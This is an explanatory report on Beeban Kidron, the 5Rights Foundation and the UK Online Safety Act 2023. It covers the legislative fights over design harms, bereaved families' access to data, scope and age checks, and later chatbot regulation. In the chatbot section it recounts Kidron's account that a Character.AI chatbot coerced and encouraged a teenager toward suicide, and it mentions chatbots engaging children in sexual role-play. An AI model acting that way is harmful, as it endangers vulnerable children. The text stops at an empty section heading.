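# Beeban Kidron, the 5Rights Foundation and the UK Online Safety Act 2023

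## Who Kidron and 5Rights are, and how they tried to change the Bill

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the UK law that makes social networks, search engines and pornography sites answerable to a regulator, Ofcom, for harm on their services. Its strongest protections are for children, and Beeban Kidron did much to shape them. Kidron is a film-maker and campaigner who founded the 5Rights Foundation (5Rights), a charity that campaigns for companies to design digital services with children's rights and safety in mind. Since 2012 she has also sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party.

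Kidron worked in film and television before she turned to technology. She directed the BBC serial *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit* and the second Bridget Jones film, and co-founded Filmclub, a charity that set up film clubs in schools. In an interview for the House of Lords' *Lord Speaker's Corner* (2023), she said she believed Filmclub was the reason for her peerage. In the early 2010s, as smartphones became cheap enough to give to a child, Kidron noticed that the children around her had gone quiet, and she began filming teenagers for a documentary, *InRealLife* (2013). The campaign that became 5Rights started the same year as iRights and registered as a charity in 2018. Kidron chaired it throughout the Bill's passage and became its honorary president in 2025.

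### The model: the Age Appropriate Design Code

Kidron had already changed the law once, while Parliament was debating the Data Protection Act 2018. She tabled an amendment, with backers from all parties, requiring the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to write a code for online services that children use. In a House of Lords podcast interview (2022), she explained that a company that earns money by collecting and spreading data has reason to keep a child online for as long as possible, with as many friends and as public a profile as possible, so a limit on the use of data is also a safety measure. The resulting Age Appropriate Design Code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. By Kidron's account, YouTube then stopped autoplay for under-18s, Google made its SafeSearch filter their default, and Instagram and TikTok stopped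 adult strangers from sending children direct messages.

Kidron wanted the Online Safety Bill to reuse three ideas from the Code: that everyone under 18 is a child, that protection should cover any service children are likely to use, not only those made for them, and that companies, before parents, are responsible for making their products safe. The Code alone was not enough because it governs only personal data. Kidron said companies were still resisting changes that affected their business model, such as no longer recommending popular material without regard to whether it is harmful.

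Kidron's experience with the Code also taught her to care about wording. In an April 2023 speech, collected with her others on the Bill in Parallel Parliament's *All 23 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), she said the Code's meaning or status had been in doubt many times over six years, as two Information Commissioners and many ministers came and went. Each time, she said, proof of what Parliament had intended settled the matter.

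### The duty of care and the Bill's path

Ministers set out the new regime's basic design in the Online Harms White Paper of April 2019. Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State at the time, told a hearing for the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and Will Perrin had persuaded him to prefer a general duty of care to a list of dos and don'ts for platforms, because a list would go out of date almost as soon as it was written. Woods added that the design of a service influences what people see and do there, and she thought it legitimate to give companies some responsibility for the results because they control that design.

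Under the duty, a company must assess how its service could harm users and take proportionate steps to reduce the risks. It answers to Ofcom, which publishes codes of practice, demands information and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of global turnover. Companies must make a separate children's risk assessment for services that children are likely to use, and meet separate child safety duties. This leaves a lot to Ofcom's judgement. Woods told the same hearing that she had perhaps been wrong about how far Ofcom would go without explicit direction in the legislation, which helps to explain why campaigners fought so hard over single phrases.

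The government published a draft Bill in May 2021. A Joint Committee of MPs and peers, including Kidron, spent 11 weeks on it and reported unanimously that December. Kidron thought the draft had become a Bill about content, and the committee tried to turn it back towards the systems and processes that companies build. The government introduced the Bill in the House of Commons, the elected chamber, on 17 March 2022. Late that year it sent the Bill back to a Commons committee and removed the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults.

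Baroness Fox of Buckley, a non-affiliated peer, welcomed that removal in a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, but warned that the rest of the Bill could still threaten adults' free expression. Kidron regretted the removal, partly because of its effect on children. She said the child safety duties had been an addition to a generally safer internet and were now "the first and only line of defence". She also feared that companies would shut children out because they would cost far more than adults in moderation, developer time and legal fees.

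The Bill reached the Lords on 18 January 2023, according to the official list of papers in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023). It then went through these stages:

| Stage | Dates in 2023 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Second Reading | 1 February | Peers debate the Bill as a whole and make no changes |
| Committee | 19 April to 22 June | Peers go through the text line by line and hear the government's position on each amendment |
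| Report | 6 to 19 July | Peers return to what is unsettled, and votes are more common |
| Third Reading | 6 September | Peers make last corrections and tidy the text |
| Exchange between the Houses | September | The Commons accepts or rejects each Lords amendment, or offers other wording (an "amendment in lieu"), until both Houses agree on one text |

Every peer can take part in the Lords Committee stage, but Kinsella (2023) noted in *Online Safety Bill*, a campaigner's account of the stage, that the government rarely accepts amendments there and peers rarely push them to a vote. Withdrawing an amendment at Committee is therefore not a sign of defeat, and often starts a negotiation that ends with the government tabling its own version at Report stage. The Bill received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, on 26 October 2023.

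### A legislator, a charity and a coalition

As a member of the House of Lords, Kidron could table amendments to the Bill. She opened her Second Reading speech by declaring her interest as chair of 5Rights. She told peers that the Secretary of State had already seen her amendments and that they were not "probing" amendments, which peers table to make a minister explain the text. When ministers agreed to write clauses on bereaved families, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, the minister steering the Bill through the Lords, promised to share the drafts with Kidron first.

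5Rights worked from outside Parliament, mainly by publishing. A month before the draft Bill appeared, it published *Ambitions for the Online Safety Bill* (2021), in which it objected that the government treated harm as extreme and individual, when many harms to children are repetitive and build up over time. It asked for a statutory safety by design framework, common standards for age assurance, codes of practice that Ofcom would enforce, and formal recognition of the United Nations' guidance on children's rights in the digital world. In June 2022 it sent joint evidence to the Commons with Woods, the children's charity NSPCC and several other groups. It also supplied research from a project called *Pathways*, in which the firm Revealing Reality built avatars based on real children and recorded what online services recommended to them. Kidron told the Lords that the avatars received self-harm,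 suicide and extreme diet material within moments of going online.

The coalition extended beyond Kidron and 5Rights. Nearly forty organisations, including the NSPCC, Barnardo's and the Internet Watch Foundation, signed 5Rights' *Letter to the Government*, which called for binding codes, effective age assurance and child safety duties on every service children are likely to use. The Bishop of Oxford also signed it. Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) records that in April 2023 the bishop spoke for amendments on harms to children that Kidron, the Conservative Lord Bethell and Labour's Lord Stevenson had also put their names to. Kidron has described this way of working as "thematic rather than tribal". Parents whose children had died formed their own group, with 5Rights' backing.

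The routes overlapped so much that it is hard to say which one produced a given change. Peers of several parties credited Kidron personally, but such thanks are customary at the end of a debate and prove little. A remark by Labour's Lord Knight of Weymouth in July 2023 is better evidence of her influence. He said he had put the Opposition's name to a set of government amendments on the basis that what was good enough for Kidron ought to be good enough for him. In its statement on the Bill's passage, 5Rights credited the children's charities and the bereaved families with making it a much better Bill.

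At Second Reading Kidron made five requests:

- The child safety duties should apply to all services likely to be accessed by children.
- Age assurance should meet a quality standard: secure, privacy-preserving, proportionate and effective.
- The children's risk assessment and a list of harms in the Bill should cover content, conduct, contact and commercial harm.
- Coroners and bereaved parents should have access to data relevant to a child's death.
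- The Bill should include children's rights.

The request about risk assessments became a dispute over whether design itself can harm a child, and led to the one major vote. The request about a dead child's data progressed more smoothly.

### Access to a dead child's data

Molly Russell was 14 when she took her own life in 2017. In a Lords debate that Kidron opened in January 2022, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2022), she described how Molly's father, Ian, had tried to get into his daughter's phone to understand what had happened. Apple staff gave him a form to fill in, but it led nowhere. The parents of Frankie Thomas, who died by suicide at 15, wrote to the head of Instagram and got no reply. The story-sharing site Wattpad refused to give Frankie's inquest full details of her activity. After the murder of 13-year-old Olly Stephens, his mother and sister searched social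 media for evidence themselves.

An inquest is a public inquiry by a coroner into how someone died. Molly's coroner and family spent five years seeking information from Instagram and Pinterest, according to 5Rights' *Bereaved families push for critical amendments to Online Safety Bill*. When Meta, Instagram's owner, handed over its data, the court learned that Molly had saved, shared or liked more than 2,000 posts related to depression, self-harm or suicide, many of which Instagram had recommended to her. The coroner concluded in September 2022 that Molly, who had depression, died by self-harm, and that the harmful effects of what she had seen online contributed "more than minimally" to her death. He could hardly have reached that finding without Meta's data, which gave families in the same position their best argument for changing the law.

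Companies defended their refusals by citing the privacy of other users. Lord Allan of Hallam, a Liberal Democrat peer who used to work for Facebook, gave a fuller account in the Report stage debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. He said company lawyers see real risk in any disclosure that the law does not compel. Staff fear that releasing sensitive material will distress other people who appear in it, and might lead them to harm themselves. Some companies are also ashamed of what the data would show. A legal order removes the lawyers' worry and makes the shame irrelevant, but the danger to other young people remains. Allan thought Parliament would have to trust Ofcom, the ICO and coroners to handle the data with care. Kidron accepted the privacy point, but said it could not explain why companies kept data from coroners and the police.

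The Joint Committee had recommended a review of coroners' powers and a consultation on parents' access, both before the Bill became law. Kidron's amendments went further. They would have made Ofcom the mediator between families and companies, required companies to preserve relevant data, and threatened senior managers with sanctions for withholding it. Five families watched from the Commons gallery on 5 December 2022 as MPs debated the Bill. On 22 June 2023, the last day of Committee, Parkinson promised government amendments and Kidron withdrew hers. She welcomed the offer, but when opening the debate she had told the House, "What we want is fewer dead children." She had reminded members that access to data comes after a death, and that the parents also wanted safety by design, age assurance and a full list of harms.

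The Lords debated the government's amendments on 10 July. Ofcom can now require any regulated service, at a coroner's request, to disclose what a dead child viewed, posted or shared, how the child came across it and what part algorithms played. Ofcom can also write an expert report for the inquest. Coroners could already demand evidence under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, but the maximum fine for refusing was £1,000. A company that defies Ofcom faces the Online Safety Act's full penalties, and a named manager can go to prison.

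Parents received much less. The largest services must publish a policy on disclosing a dead child's data, run a helpline, reply to requests in writing and offer a way to complain, but these duties do not require them to hand over the data. Smaller services have none of these duties, although Kidron had warned that children often end up on small sites with weaker protections. She also failed to win a new rule compelling senior managers to attend inquests. Parkinson answered that coroners already had the power to summon them. Kidron had pointed out in June that Wattpad did not appear at Frankie Thomas's inquest and that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, did not appear at Molly Russell's.

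Ministers left other matters for later, saying they would use the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill to make companies preserve data after a child's death, and would explore giving bereaved parents data rights. They also promised to negotiate with the US government over its Stored Communications Act, which can stop American companies from releasing private messages. The data Bill lapsed at the 2024 general election. Its successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, provided for Ofcom to order companies to preserve a child's data during a coroner's investigation, but gave parents no right to see it.

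Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools died in April 2022, before the new coroners' powers existed, collected 126,033 signatures on a UK Parliament petition for parents to have full access to a child's accounts, whether the child is alive or has died. MPs debated it on 13 January 2025. A year later, Parliament was still considering changes to how coroners obtain data. In a Lords exchange on 27 January 2026, published as Parallel Parliament's *TikTok* (2026), a peer pointed to amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill meant to guarantee coroners and police the data they need. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the government was "actively considering options to strengthen the process".

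## Children's risk assessments and whether design itself can harm

Kidron's main dispute with ministers was about what a children's risk assessment should cover. Both sides accepted that companies should assess how likely children are to come across harmful content, such as a video praising self-harm. They disagreed about harm that does not depend on what the child sees. An app that shows a child's live location can lead a stranger to the child even if nobody has posted anything objectionable, and a feed that never ends can keep a child from sleeping whatever is in it. Kidron wanted the law to recognise such harms in their own right. Ministers accepted that design could raise or lower the risk of harm, but would not write into the Bill that a feature could be harmful in itself.

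### The four Cs

Kidron first tried to settle the question with a list. Her amendment 93, in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Committee of the Whole House* (2023), would have added a schedule of online harms to children under four headings, often called the four Cs:

- **Content:** pornography, sexual or violent material unsuitable for the child's age, and material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
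- **Contact:** approaches from unknown adults, encouragement to try dangerous challenges, and predatory use of location sharing or livestreaming.
- **Conduct:** bullying, threats, stalking and the sharing of intimate images without consent.
- **Commercial:** the frequency and volume of recommendations, nudges to stay longer, unfair terms of use and biased automated decisions.

A companion, Amendment 20, would have rebuilt the risk assessment around this schedule. It would have required companies to consider their default settings, their business model, risks that build up over time and the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child.

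At that point the Bill left the Secretary of State to name the kinds of harmful content later, in regulations. Barnardo's objected in its *Online Safety Briefing* (2023) that companies and Ofcom would have to wait for that list before the child safety duties could take effect. The government conceded the point, and its July amendments wrote two classes of harmful content into the Bill. "Primary priority content" is pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority content" includes bullying, abuse and incitement to hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts and harmful substances. A residual class, "non-designated content", covers other kinds that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

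Much of what Kidron had listed under content and conduct therefore entered the Bill, but only as kinds of content. Commercial harm fared worst, because the Bill excluded harm from content's financial impact and Kidron failed to remove the exclusion. In the Committee debate of 2 May 2023, as published on Parallel Parliament, she had said that more than half of the 100 top-grossing phone apps contained loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with random contents.

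The government also conceded that harm can be cumulative. Under its amendments, harm from content includes harm that builds up when a child repeatedly encounters the same kind of material, or a combination of different kinds, including through an algorithm. A second change covered the greater risk that several functionalities can create together. Kidron had asked for this with Molly Russell in mind and welcomed it, but pointed out that ministers had accepted cumulative harm only where content caused it. She had also proposed her schedule again using the government's own terms, priority and non-designated harms, and ministers had rejected that too.

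### What Kidron proposed at Report stage

After losing the schedule, Kidron tried to write design into the duties themselves. UK Parliament's *Second Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023) contains the text of the amendments. The Bill required companies to assess the risk of children encountering three classes of harmful content. Amendment 35 added a fourth item, "features, functionalities or behaviours" harmful to children. Amendment 36 created a duty to mitigate the impact of harm from such features, and amendment 37A a duty to protect the age groups at risk from them. Amendment 85 imposed a duty like amendment 36's on search engines.

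For children, Amendment 281F would have defined harm to include the potential impact of a service's design and operation "separately and additionally from harms arising from content". It listed eight considerations, including visible popularity scores and compulsive reward loops, real-time features such as geolocation and livestreaming, "content neutral" systems that choose a child's feed or contacts, and the fact that one service can make a child less safe on another.

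The last of the eight was that artificial intelligence and machine-generated and immersive environments may cause new harms. Ministers had their own amendments on AI, but these treated it as a source of content. One made clear that the Bill's references to automated tools include bots, and another that a person who offers a generative tool on a pornography service controls what it generates. Amendment 281F would have taken account of harm from the AI system or virtual world itself. In May, Kidron had quoted the psychoanalyst Norman Doidge, who expected AI to identify images a person could not resist and target that person with them.

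None of these amendments banned a feature. Amendments 36 and 37A were part of duties to use proportionate measures or systems, and amendment 36 required a company only to mitigate the impact of harm. Kidron made them sound more absolute when she told peers that companies would have a duty to make features suitable for a child's age and not to harm children, "full stop".

### The case for naming design, and the government's answer

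In her opening speech on 10 July, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Kidron said that companies choose features for commercial reasons, to keep people on a service or bring in new users. She argued that some of these features harm children regardless of the content they carry. Her examples were the small rewards that make scrolling compulsive and a period when, by her account, Pokémon ended every game in a McDonald's car park. The Bill had three classes of harmful content but no class for harm that comes from design.

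She expected the minister to reply that the risk assessment already covered features. She asked why the government also needed to define the safety duties and harm if the assessment were all that mattered. Those definitions had legal effect, she argued, so leaving design out of them would have legal effect too. She added that no one could be certain what form harm would take next. Nobody had thought about TikTok when work on the Bill began, she said, and the new service Threads had just gained 70 million users in a day.

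Kidron also argued that the law should measure harm rather than harmful content, because people can always dispute whether a post is harmful, while the outcome for a child is definitive. At Molly Russell's inquest she had watched Meta's representative maintain that images of a young woman with blood running down her legs did not meet the company's definition of harmful content. But her argument was optimistic about how easily harm can be proved, since the same inquest had shown how much time and data a coroner may need to establish what contributed to a child's death.

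Lord Parkinson accepted much of this. In his reply, recorded on Parallel Parliament, he said a platform's functionalities and design were "often the single biggest factor" in whether a child suffers harm. But he thought the Bill already dealt with them, because the child safety duties applied to how a service is designed, operated and used as well as to the content on it. A company with a direct messaging function, for example, would have to assess how the function increased the risk of bullying and then reduce that risk. He thought new wording that did not fit this structure might weaken it or create doubt that companies could exploit.

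Parkinson had given a more concrete warning in May, when Kidron and her allies were trying to delete the word "content" from the duties. Without it, he said, a company might be held responsible for harm from an advertising campaign it ran outside its own service. Kidron suggested defining harm more tightly, and he agreed that the drafting needed further thought. The July amendments were narrower, but amendment 35 still covered harmful "behaviours" beyond those that a service's design enabled or created.

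Baroness Fox had raised a different objection in Committee, arguing that a law about systems still affects speech because changing a system also changes what people can see. She recalled that Facebook had removed a post by the Anne Frank Centre in 2018 because it included a Holocaust photograph of undressed children, and in 2016 had taken down the famous picture of a naked girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam. The concern is fair, but in both examples a company removed images, and a law built around harmful content is at least as likely to encourage such removals.

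Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, meant to support Kidron but read out the passage most awkward for her argument. It came from the report of the Joint Committee, on which she had sat, and described design risks as always present but added that they "only materialise when the content concerned is harmful". That is close to Parkinson's view, but it does not fit every case, because a predator can follow a child's live location without any harmful content. Kidron's argument was strongest on contact and compulsive use, and weaker where a feature harmed a child by leading them to something harmful.

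Several peers could not see why the government resisted. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, was willing to believe the wording was flawed but did not understand how mentioning such harms could make the Bill worse. Baroness Morgan, a fellow Conservative and former Culture Secretary, asked whether the companies had been pushing back.

### The vote of 10 July and the September settlement

Parkinson offered to keep talking and to bring something back at Third Reading. He warned that a vote would rule this out, because the Lords would then have decided the matter. Lord Stevenson, for Labour, thought a deal was so close that a vote was unnecessary, although his party had instructed its peers to support Kidron. The government had already told her that stand-alone design harms were "a red line", and she pressed amendment 35 to a vote.

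Peers passed it by 240 votes to 168. The official division record lists 114 Labour peers, 61 Liberal Democrats and 50 crossbenchers on Kidron's side, along with three bishops and five Conservatives, including Harding and Morgan. All but six of the votes against came from Conservatives. Peers then passed Amendments 36 and 37A without another vote.

Two months after Kidron's victory, the government replaced her amendments with wording that ministers had negotiated with her and other parliamentarians, with much help from Jeremy Wright. In the Commons debate of 12 September 2023, the minister Paul Scully said her amendments treated design and functionalities as "sources of harm in and of themselves". He said the government agreed with her objective, but that her wording did not work within the Bill's framework and risked legal confusion and delay. The Lords accepted the replacement a week later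 without a vote.

Parliament renumbered the amendments when the Bill went back to the Commons, which makes them hard to follow. Their order and wording give these matches:

| Report stage | Lords amendment | Kidron's aim | What happened in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 17 | Assess harmful features alongside harmful content | Amendments 17A and 17B replaced it; now in section 11 |
| 36 | 20 | Mitigate the impact of harm from features | The Commons rejected it |
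| 37A | 22 | Protect age groups at risk from features | The Commons rejected it |
| 85 | 81 | Mitigate harm from features of search engines | Amendments 81A to 81C replaced it with duties to assess; now in section 28 |
| 240 | 182 | Remove "presented by content" from a clause on Ofcom's duties | Amendment 182A removed only "content on" |

The formal reason for rejecting amendments 20 and 22, printed with the motions on Parallel Parliament, was that the Bill already made "sufficient provision" for companies to mitigate harm to children. A small change to amendment 182 favoured Kidron by replacing a phrase about harm presented by content on regulated services with one about harm presented by the services themselves. The amendment guides Ofcom but puts no duty on companies.

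Amendment 281F, Kidron's list of eight considerations, never reached the Commons. MPs accepted every Lords amendment that they did not replace, reject or alter, and hers was not among those they disputed, so it would be in the Act if peers had sent it to them. The definition of harm in section 234 contains the government's wording on cumulative harm but none of Kidron's considerations, so it also omits her reference to artificial intelligence.

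### What the enacted words require

Section 11 requires user-to-user services that children are likely to use, such as social networks, to assess how far their design "affects the level of risk of harm that might be suffered by children". Companies must identify the functionalities that present higher risks, including any that let adults search for or contact other users. They must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, and how that use affects the risk. Section 28 sets similar requirements for search engines and gives predictive search, which suggests how to complete a query, as its example of a riskier functionality.

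Section 12(2) requires a company to take proportionate measures to mitigate and manage the risks of harm identified in its latest assessment. A company may therefore have to change a feature, but only if its own assessment finds that the feature poses a risk. Amendment 36 would have applied to harm from a feature whether or not the assessment had identified it. The Act imposes duties that do not depend on the assessment's findings for harmful content, but not for features. Section 12(2) separately requires companies to mitigate the impact of harmful content, and section 12(3) requires them to keep children from encountering it.

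Section 11 is open to different readings on whether it covers harm that involves no harmful content. Its wording on design refers to harm that children might suffer and does not state that content must cause it, which supports Kidron's reading. Parkinson's assurance in September that companies must deliver robust protections for children "on all areas of their service" also supports her reading. Scully's statement that the government was replacing amendments that treated features as sources of harm counts against it. Kidron had learned from the Age Appropriate Design Code how useful a clear record of Parliament's intention could be, but the record on this point was mixed. Ofcom had to choose a reading when it wrote the codes.

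### "Safe by design" in section 1

Section 1 states that the duties on companies seek to secure services that are "safe by design", which might seem to settle whether design itself can harm. The phrase goes back to Committee amendment 1, which Stevenson tabled with Kidron, Clement-Jones and the Conservative Lord Gilbert to carry out a recommendation of the Joint Committee. The amendment listed the Act's purposes, including applying safety by design as an overarching principle and identifying and mitigating reasonably foreseeable harm "arising from the operation and design" of services. It would have required the Secretary of State and Ofcom to have regard to all of these purposes.

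The government's version, in UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report* (2023), kept the phrase "safe by design", and Kidron signed it. It left out the purpose about foreseeable harm from design and the requirement to have regard to the purposes. It also described the risks that companies must manage as those from illegal content and activity, and from "content and activity that is harmful to children".

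Parkinson cited this clause on 10 July as proof that the Bill already covered features. It supports a broad reading of the later sections, particularly because it refers to activity as well as content. But section 1 only describes what the other duties are meant to achieve. A company cannot breach it, so it could not replace the duties in amendments 36 and 37A.

### Three features under both texts

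Kidron's side gained its clearest wording in the Act on autoplay, which starts the next video without the user choosing it. Amendment 281A, tabled by the crossbencher Lord Russell of Liverpool and supported by Kidron, would have added autoplay, infinite scroll, loot boxes and notifications that are on by default to the Act's list of functionalities. Church in Parliament records the Bishop of Oxford praising this list of functions that encourage addiction. The additions did not become law, but section 11 uses a feature that plays content automatically as its example of a feature that affects how much children use a service.

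A company must therefore assess how autoplay affects the time children spend on its service and how that time affects their risk of harm. If it finds that long sessions harm younger children's sleep or mood, and if harm has the broad meaning, section 12(2) requires proportionate measures, such as turning autoplay off for them. If it concludes that the extra time is harmless, it does not have to do anything more about autoplay. Ofcom can challenge a poor assessment but must then show what the company missed. Kidron's text would also have imposed a duty concerning the harm itself, which would have applied whatever the company concluded.

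Lord Russell described a harder case, in which a girl he called Milly accepts a search suggestion about weight loss and infinite scroll brings her a stream of videos of ever thinner women, none extreme enough to count as primary priority content. Parkinson answered that the new wording on cumulative harm covered an algorithm that bombards a child in this way, and that companies would have to mitigate the risk. However, the stronger duty to keep children from encountering harmful content still applies only where the risk comes from the nature of the content, not from the fact of its dissemination. Russell had tried to remove this limit, but Parkinson objected that companies would then have to shield children from harmless material because seeing a lot of it might hurt them.

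The enacted text comes closest to what Kidron wanted on live location sharing. She said that geolocation is useful in a map but dangerous when it shows a predator where a child is. Harding told peers that she was tracking her teenage daughter on a school tour of America, and that she was glad she could but frightened by how easily someone else could do the same. The Act lists sharing a user's location as a functionality, so a company has to consider it when it assesses its design. An attack by a stranger is plainly physical harm, and no company could sensibly rate the risk as nil if adults it knows nothing about can see where a child is. It would then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by hiding children's locations from people they have not approved. Amendments 36 and 37A would have led to much the same result more directly and left less room for a careless assessment.

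The two texts differ most on friend suggestions. Kidron said that services pushed 13-year-old boys towards Andrew Tate, an influencer known for misogyny, simply because they resembled other boys their age, one of whom had already visited his material. She said this had happened to hundreds of thousands of children, but gave no source for either claim. Barnardo's had described a related problem, that suggestions can pressure children to connect with strangers or with accounts showing inappropriate material.

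Amendment 281F would have expressly covered such a system, as a content-neutral one that chooses a child's contacts. The company would have had to assess how grouping boys this way affected them, and to mitigate any harm. Under the Act it must still assess how the design of its suggestions affects risk, but the functionalities that section 11 singles out let adults find or contact users, whereas this service matches children with other children. Videos that are abusive about women or incite hatred of them are priority content, and the company must protect the age groups at risk from them. But much of what draws boys to such an influencer may be boasting about money, fitness and success, which falls into neither category. The company could remove the worst videos and go on matching the boys as before, unless its own assessment had found that the matching put them at risk.

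## Which services are covered and how they must check age

A company has child safety duties only if the Act covers its service and children are likely to use it. To meet those duties, the company usually needs some idea of which users are children. Kidron and 5Rights wanted the Act to cover many more services than it does, but had little success. They were much more successful on age checks, though Kidron did not get the privacy rules she wanted alongside them.

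### The request to cover every service children use

In its *Online Safety Bill briefing* (2022), 5Rights asked for the Bill to apply to all services likely to be accessed by children, as the Age Appropriate Design Code does. The Bill dealt mainly with user-to-user services and search engines, so it left out a blog promoting anorexia if its owner wrote all the posts, and popular children's games that encouraged gambling but had no user-made content. 5Rights thought parents could not be expected to know these distinctions.

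The Joint Committee had recommended matching the Code's scope, and the government refused. In a separate analysis that month, 5Rights (2022) argued that the change would not burden any new companies, because the Code already required the same companies to work out whether children used their services. Ministers had also just made an exception by adding pornography sites that publish their own material. The argument about burden was weaker than it looked, because the Code governs what a company does with children's data, and a duty to assess and reduce other harms is more work for both the company and the regulator.

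At Committee stage, Kidron proposed an amendment to widen the definition of a regulated service in clause 3. It would have added other internet services that children were likely to use and that enabled or promoted harm to them. She withdrew the amendment, and the government never produced its own version. The Act puts the child safety duties on user-to-user services and search engines, and gives pornography publishers a narrower duty to keep children away from their material. Anorexia blogs and gambling-style games that fit none of these categories are still not covered.

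Within the main categories, though, a company cannot easily claim that it has no child users. Each service must carry out a children's access assessment, and Ofcom expects most services without highly effective age checks to come within the duties (*Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, 2024). The government tightened the access test in July 2023. A company can now conclude that children cannot access its service only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. The March 2022 Bill had mentioned age verification only as an example of a suitable system.

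### AI chatbots

Chatbots fit these categories badly, because the categories depend on where content comes from and a chatbot generates its own. By November 2026, eight in ten UK children were using chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

Two ministers conceded in March 2026 that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that it covers a chatbot that meets the definition of a search service or a user-to-user service. A chatbot can qualify if it searches the web or lets users share with each other what they make. A chatbot that answers only from its underlying model and has no way to share content is not covered.

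The Act has a separate rule for pornography. Section 79, as enacted, covers pornographic images that a tool generates from a user's prompt, even if nobody else sees them. It exempts pornography that consists only of text, so this part of the Act does not require age checks for a chatbot that engages a child in written sexual role-play.

Kidron raised the gap in debates on the Crime and Policing Bill. In a speech from October 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), she complained that Parliament and Ofcom still disagreed about the Online Safety Act's scope. She first proposed requiring online services, including AI models, to assess whether people could use them to create images of child sexual abuse. Peers rejected a version of this by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to the division list in UK Parliament's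 *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

On 18 March she returned with a set of proposed criminal offences. The one printed in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the official record, concerned chatbots that promote terrorism or threaten national security or public safety. It would have been a crime to supply such a chatbot, to supply a chatbot without assessing it for those risks, or to release one without acting on a risk the assessment had found. The maximum sentence was five years in prison. According to a supporter's summary in Hansard, the full set would also have outlawed coercive design and made senior executives personally liable.

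The government preferred to let the Secretary of State bring chatbots under the Act later, by regulations. Kidron objected that the government's amendment did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal content and left a child in trouble with nobody to turn to. Officials had told her they intended to narrow the amendment's very broad wording when they wrote the regulations. She also spoke of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell had died by suicide after, in Kidron's account, a chatbot coerced and encouraged him. The service, Character.AI, then barred under-18s, but Kidron said many others had no such restriction.

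Lord Hanson, speaking for the government, asked for time to consult and get the rules right. Peers backed Kidron by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC. The same day, they approved the government's power by 83 votes to 64, according to UK Parliament's record. The Bill therefore went back to the Commons with both Kidron's proposal and the government's power.

MPs kept the power but rejected the offences, as Figueiredo (2026) reported on 15 April in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The government offered a progress report by the end of the year in place of Kidron's amendments. Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that this was more process and no action, and, according to Hansard, she called another vote to send her amendments back.

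The Bill became law on 29 April. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that chatbots are due to come under the rules on illegal content. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a note by the law firm Clyde & Co, also lists a new offence of making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. That is hard to reconcile with the Commons vote, unless the firm means the Act's separate offence on tools for generating child abuse images.

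Rules that cover only illegal content would not address much of Kidron's complaint. Encouraging suicide is a crime, but encouraging an eating disorder generally is not. A social network must keep both kinds of material from children, but under such rules a chatbot that answers only from its own model would have to deal only with material encouraging suicide. In June 2026 the UK government went further, announcing that it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and stop other chatbots from offering children sexual role-play. In July it added compulsory breaks for under-18s to its plans, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). The breaks would apply regardless of a chatbot's output, so they are the kind of design rule Kidron could not get in 2023.

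### Why Kidron wanted standards for every age check

Age assurance is the general term for finding out how old a user is. It includes age verification, which establishes age from evidence such as a passport, and age estimation, which infers it, for example from the user's face. The Act recognises only these two methods, and asking users to state their age counts as neither.

In 2021, before the Online Safety Bill reached Parliament, Kidron tried to regulate age checks through the Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill. It was a private member's bill, proposed without government sponsorship, and did not become law. 5Rights continued to ask for binding standards of effectiveness, security and privacy, while the government planned to rely on voluntary industry standards. The charity thought companies already had the technology to check age but did not want the responsibilities that came with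 knowing a user was a child.

In April 2023, Barnardo's cited Ofcom figures showing that the ages users gave were unreliable. Sixty per cent of children aged 8 to 11 had a social media profile, although most services set a minimum age of 13. Among 8 to 15-year-olds with a profile, almost half had an account age of 16 or over. A service that relied on stated ages could therefore fail to apply its protections for children to these users. Barnardo's also worried about age checks that collected too much data or kept children out of places they had a right to be.

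That month Kidron, Lord Bethell, Lord Stevenson and the Bishop of Oxford tabled a package of amendments on age assurance and harms to children, with the support of 24 organisations. For pornography on any kind of service, a company would have to confirm "beyond reasonable doubt" that the user was not a child. For other content, the strength of the check would depend on the risk, and a harmless service might not need one. Ofcom would set minimum standards for every age-check system, whoever ran it. The principles behind the standards included collecting as little data as possible, using it only to check age, letting users challenge a wrong result and not keeping children from news, health and education services without good reason.

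### The government's July 2023 amendments

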